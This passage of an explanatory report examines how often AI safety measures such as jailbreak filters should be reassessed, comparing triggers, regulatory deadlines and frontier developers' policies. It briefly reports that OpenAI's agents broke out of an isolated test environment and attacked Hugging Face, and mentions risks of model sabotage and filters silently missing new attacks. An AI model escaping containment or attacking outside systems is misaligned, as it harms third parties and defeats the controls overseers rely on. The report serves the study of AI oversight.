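This makes sense for a warning signal, but the result is not a probability that the system is safe. Under the same assumption, groups of 100 frames would reduce the penalty for the same bad frame from 8% of belief to 1%. Herd and Heinemann designed the method to respond quickly rather than follow the usual rules of probability, and they say the thresholds may need extensive tuning. They tested it only in simulation, where the position of every cone is known, whereas on a real road someone would first have to find the missed cones.

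They suggest that uncertainty could grow with time when no new evidence arrives, but they leave the details to future work. The idea matters for reliability intervals because it would stop an old result from supporting a claim indefinitely just because nobody had contradicted it.

After a violation, engineers have to find the cause before deciding what to do. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driverless truck that must stop safely in heavy snow. One indicator is how often the truck fails to recognise snowfall. If that rate is too high, the company might fit different sensors or restrict where the truck may drive, and revise the safety case to match. In other cases, especially soon after launch, Loba and colleagues expect engineers to find that the threshold or the assumptions behind it were wrong.

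Changing a threshold after a violation is also the easiest way to silence an inconvenient alarm, so someone outside the team should approve the change. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends setting separate thresholds in advance for issuing a warning and for stopping the system. It treats retraining as one option after an investigation, since retraining a model would not have fixed the Mayo Clinic's missing laboratory code.

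### A trigger with a latest date

A trigger is useful mainly because it can prompt a reassessment quickly. Some failures never set one off, though, and that is the main reason to fix a date as well. If reviewers don't recognise a new kind of attack, they record no misses, and the cumulative sum stays at zero. Only a more thorough search is likely to find the problem, and somebody has to schedule it. An owner should therefore set both a trigger and a date, and reassess at whichever comes first.

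Li and colleagues adopt this rule for their bacteria classifier. The laboratory retrains it every six months and immediately after an alert. A new version replaces the old one only if it ranks a recent set of samples at least as well.

The latest date for reassessment depends on how fast performance declines unnoticed. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency visits. Without retraining, the model ranked patients correctly 87.5% of the time, compared with 89.3% when retrained every six months and 89.2% when retrained quarterly, so retraining every six months was often enough in that setting.

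*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found little difference between weekly, fortnightly and monthly retraining. Without retraining, the score fell from 85.2% in 2019 to 79.9% in 2024. The model also increasingly underestimated admissions among the children it rated as higher risk.

Attackers give a filter's owner less time. If the dated tests support three months, the interval could end at the first of these events:

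- the cumulative sum reaches its threshold;
- the filter, the chatbot behind it or the accepted types of input change;
- reviewers confirm too few dangerous requests for the alarm to work;
- three months have passed.

The third condition is easy to overlook. With 50 confirmed requests a week, a doubled miss rate would probably set off the alarm before the three months ended. With only five a week, reviewers would expect 1.3 misses in three months at the old rate and 2.6 at the doubled one. Those numbers are too close to tell apart, so the absence of an alarm would be almost no evidence that the filter had not got worse.

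The owner also needs a plan for the time after an alarm. If detection takes seven and a half weeks and a new filter takes two more, users spend nine and a half weeks with twice the usual number of misses. Lowering the filter's blocking threshold on the day of the alarm would catch some of the missed requests during the last two weeks, but it would also block more harmless ones.

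## Reassessment dates in regulations and company policies

The owner of a small filter can decide privately when to retest it, but large AI developers increasingly have to commit to a date in public, because lawmakers have begun to set dates and some companies have published their own. These laws and policies show which intervals lawmakers and companies choose, and whether they base them on failure rates, decay curves or confidence horizons.

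### Dates set by regulators

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models are capable enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. A company can meet these duties by signing the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). It then sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month.

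Some events also trigger a reassessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies complete the full risk assessment before they release a new model in the EU or significantly update an existing one. They must also update the report if an incident, or anything else, seriously undermines their reasons for accepting the risks. This update requirement matters when a model stays the same while attackers find new ways to misuse it, since the six-month rule may not apply, but it only helps if someone notices the attacks.

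In July 2026 Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety duties on large AI developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Of the three, only Illinois requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The penalty for violating the law is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

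Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a way to get independent verification instead of relying only on what developers write about themselves. That is a good reason to use outside auditors, but it doesn't explain why the audits should be annual. Skadden notes that the start date gives developers time to set up compliance programmes and coordinate them with those for the other states.

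Illinois has event-based deadlines as well as an annual audit. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), developers must publish a report before they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) lists a 72-hour limit for reporting a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

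US banks have had a yearly date for much longer, and their regulators have recently moved away from it. Under guidance from 2011, banks were expected to review every model at least once a year to check that it still worked as intended. In October 2025 the OCC, one of three federal bank regulators, told small banks that they did not have to validate their models annually and could choose a frequency that suited their risks.

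In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC withdrew the old guidance. The Federal Reserve expects the replacement to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026), and the OCC describes it as risk-based (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). The FDIC said that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise banks for departing from it (quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026).

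The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, though it covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A bank can look to the guidance for principles on validating and monitoring a classifier that scores loan applications, but the guidance does not apply to the bank's chatbot.

### Changes approved in advance

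US rules for medical devices start from the change instead of the calendar. Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays and wants to retrain it as more hospitals supply images. It might otherwise have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each time. Since December 2022, US law has let companies get such changes approved in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's guidance asks for three things:

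- a description of the changes the company intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the scores that a new version has to reach;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If the plan says that a new version must find at least 95% of fractures, the company can release one that finds 96% without another application, but has to keep the old version if the new one finds only 93%. A change that the plan does not cover, such as a new use for the software, generally needs a new application.

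This is close to a regression test on a new filter, with the advantage that the company fixes the pass mark before it sees the results. The third part of the plan also addresses the cumulative effect of many small changes, which *R-BED* leaves to its users. But the plan applies only when the company changes something. If the company never retrains the software, it never has to run the plan's tests, even if the hospital's patients are now very different.

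The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Under the version of its standing order that took effect in June 2025, companies had five days to report a serious crash, such as one that killed someone or set off an airbag, and reported less serious ones monthly. An analyst can use these reports to estimate failure rates, as operators do with smoke detectors. However, the order doesn't set a number of crashes or miles after which a company must reassess its software, so the regulator has to decide whether to investigate.

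### From compute to the calendar

The first company policies measured the interval between reassessments partly in *effective compute*, rather than by dates or events alone. Effective compute is the amount of computing used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The companies reasoned that a model trained with much more of it might have dangerous new abilities.

OpenAI planned to test for dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Anthropic set its interval at a fourfold increase or three months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these policies with Google DeepMind's, which in 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version replaced these figures with a promise to test its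 most powerful models regularly.

How long these intervals last depends on the pace of progress. In an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective compute grows ninefold in a year. It then grows by a factor $f$ in

$$T = 12 \times \frac{\ln f}{\ln 9} \text{ months},$$

which is 3.8 months for a doubling, 7.6 for a fourfold increase and 9.8 for a sixfold one. If progress went twice as fast, so that a year brought an 81-fold increase, each of these times would halve. An interval measured in compute therefore gets shorter when progress speeds up, which a calendar date cannot do.

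In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. In October 2024 it lengthened the limit to six months, explaining that the shorter one had made teams prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods.

The current policy, in force since July 2026, no longer mentions a multiple of compute. Anthropic now publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model, Anthropic has 30 days to publish such an analysis.

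Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports describes the company's models as they were on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date can therefore go about seven months without being covered by a Risk Report, unless it is significantly more capable than earlier ones. Until then, outsiders can read the system card that Anthropic publishes with each release. Anthropic introduced the 30-day allowance because it wanted Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months.

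### Safety cases during training

OpenAI has moved towards setting conditions that developers must meet before they continue training. During a test in July 2026, its AI agents broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

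*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account by 卜 on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, describes how a training run can be stopped under OpenAI's guidelines. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the case for the run and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, a prepared plan for pausing all related training takes effect. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time.

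Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to deployment in a given context. A safety case is harder to write for a model in training because the weights keep changing, so a case written on Monday no longer describes the model by Friday. The argument therefore has to rest largely on the controls around the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accordingly gives isolation and monitoring a larger role during training, and the model's own behaviour a larger role after release.

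*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that the September guidelines do not cover the use of finished models. In November, OpenAI said that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. Such a review can delay a release for a long time, and OpenAI says it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. But this requirement does not trigger another review after a model's public release, because there is no later stage.

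### The intervals compared

| Document | Unit | Length | Reason given | What happens when the interval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Time and event | Six months for the most capable models; before a release or significant update | Companies should assess safeguards continuously | An update to the model has to wait for the assessment; a model already on sale can stay |
| Illinois law | Time and event | One year for audits; before a new or substantially modified model | Independent verification | Fines for violations |
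| FDA change plans | Event | Each planned change | Avoids a new application for every change | The company cannot release a version that fails |
| US bank guidance | Time, until April 2026 | At least yearly; now the bank decides | Effort should match risk | No criticism from supervisors |
| NHTSA order (June 2025) | Event and time | Five days after a serious crash; monthly for lesser ones | Timely information about crashes | The regulator may investigate |
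| Anthropic, 2023–24 | Compute and time | Fourfold growth or three months | Detecting dangerous abilities early | After a three-day overrun, the limit became six months |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Time and event | Three to six months; sooner for much more capable or riskier models | Thorough reports that last for months | No automatic effect on the models |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Compute and time | Sixfold growth and three months of fine-tuning | Detecting dangerous abilities early | Nothing automatic, since this was only an aim |
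| OpenAI, 2026 | Event | Before a frontier training run starts or continues | Growing capabilities and recent incidents | The run has to wait or pause |

Missing an assessment has the strongest effect when the deadline is an event rather than a date. A company that hasn't finished its assessment can't release the new version or continue the training run, so it has a reason to finish. When a date passes without an assessment, the existing model usually keeps running. None of the dates in the table takes an AI model out of service, whereas an airliner has to stop flying when it reaches its limit of validity.

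Almost none of the documents base the reassessment interval on how much a system is used, although engineers count flights for engine discs and the number of times reactor protection systems are called on to act. A model with a thousand users may therefore have the same reassessment date as one with a billion.

### Where the numbers come from

Where the documents explain the length of an interval, they cite workload, thoroughness or preparation time. None of the intervals is based on a measured failure rate, a decay curve or a confidence horizon. No document explains why an audit should happen every 12 months rather than every 8 or 20. The most likely reason is that a year fits the way companies already budget and keep accounts. Illinois also uses the previous year's revenue to decide who needs an audit.

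Anthropic's original policy came closest to a calculated interval. It called for tests strict enough that a model that passed would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous ability. The company would test again at every fourfold increase, so it would see the ability approaching. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, the tests would come after 7.6 months and the dangerous ability after 9.8 at the earliest, leaving about two months to prepare. Airlines time inspections for cracks in the same way, so that a crack too small to find in one inspection cannot become dangerous before the next.

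Engineers have measured how fast cracks grow, but Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its techniques could not confidently predict margins such as the sixfold one in its policy. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The policy then replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates of what further growth would bring.

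*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* supports its criticism with research in which language models fully acquired one ability, learning from examples in the prompt, as compute increased fivefold. A dangerous ability might then appear within a threefold increase, and tests at every fourfold increase would come too late. One ability is weak evidence for how others will develop, but more data of this kind could settle how often to test.

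Company safety policies cover much more than filters, but a filter shows how much a reassessment interval set at a round number can differ from one based on measurements. If the miss rate of the jailbreak detector tested on attacks from 2023 rose steadily, it passed 2% after about three months and reached 3.7% after six, and it would reach 7.3% after a year. An owner who could accept a miss rate of only 2% would have to retest the detector at least twice as often as the EU code calls for a new report.

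Growing use causes a similar problem. For the chatbot whose use doubles every three months, the confidence horizon was about eight months, which covers the six-month reassessment date but not the annual one. Even that horizon depends on more prior confidence than most assessors could defend for a language model.

Engineers also use round numbers, such as the 18 months that Hauge and Lundteigen chose for their pressure-release valves, but anyone can use the failure counts behind that interval to check whether it is still right. The yearly and six-monthly dates for AI are not based on such a calculation, so nobody can say how wrong they would be if attackers became twice as active.

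### What round dates are good for

A fixed reassessment date is useful even when the interval behind it is a guess. Staff can plan their work around it, auditors can book the time, and outsiders can tell when a report is overdue. Anthropic found its three-day overrun by checking its record against the number of months it had committed to, which would have been impossible if it had only promised to test "regularly".

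Companies can also overlook an event more easily than they can postpone a fixed date. Many of the events in the table depend on the developer's judgement, such as whether a model is "significantly more capable" than the last one. Such judgements are getting harder. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and required more subjective assessments than it would like. By July it had revised its definition of the current threshold twice more. If a company misjudges such an event, the next fixed date gives it another chance to find the problem.

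The main objection to fixed dates is that a lot can change between them. If the company with the chatbot releases a new version of its filter every month, a yearly audit comes after twelve versions, eleven of which are no longer in use. A fault in one of those eleven may have caused harm and then disappeared before the audit. Even for a single version, a sudden fault would go undetected for six months on average if the only test were annual. Fixed dates can also make the testing worse, as Anthropic found when its three-month limit encouraged hurried work.

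The rules also change between audits. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and about once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy. A reviewer covering that period would have to work out which version applied to each decision.

An annual check is easier to defend if it examines the company's procedures instead of its latest model. A company can use the same procedure to test and approve all twelve versions of a filter, and an auditor can examine how the company applied it to each one. The Illinois audit is this kind of check because it concerns compliance, and Anthropic states that its annual review covers procedure, not results. Bank models and engine overhauls change slowly enough for one visit a year to cover both the procedure and the product, but a filter that faces attackers changes too quickly for that.

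A company could therefore pass its audit in January 2028 because it had run every test its framework required, even though a new attack had been getting past its filter since November.
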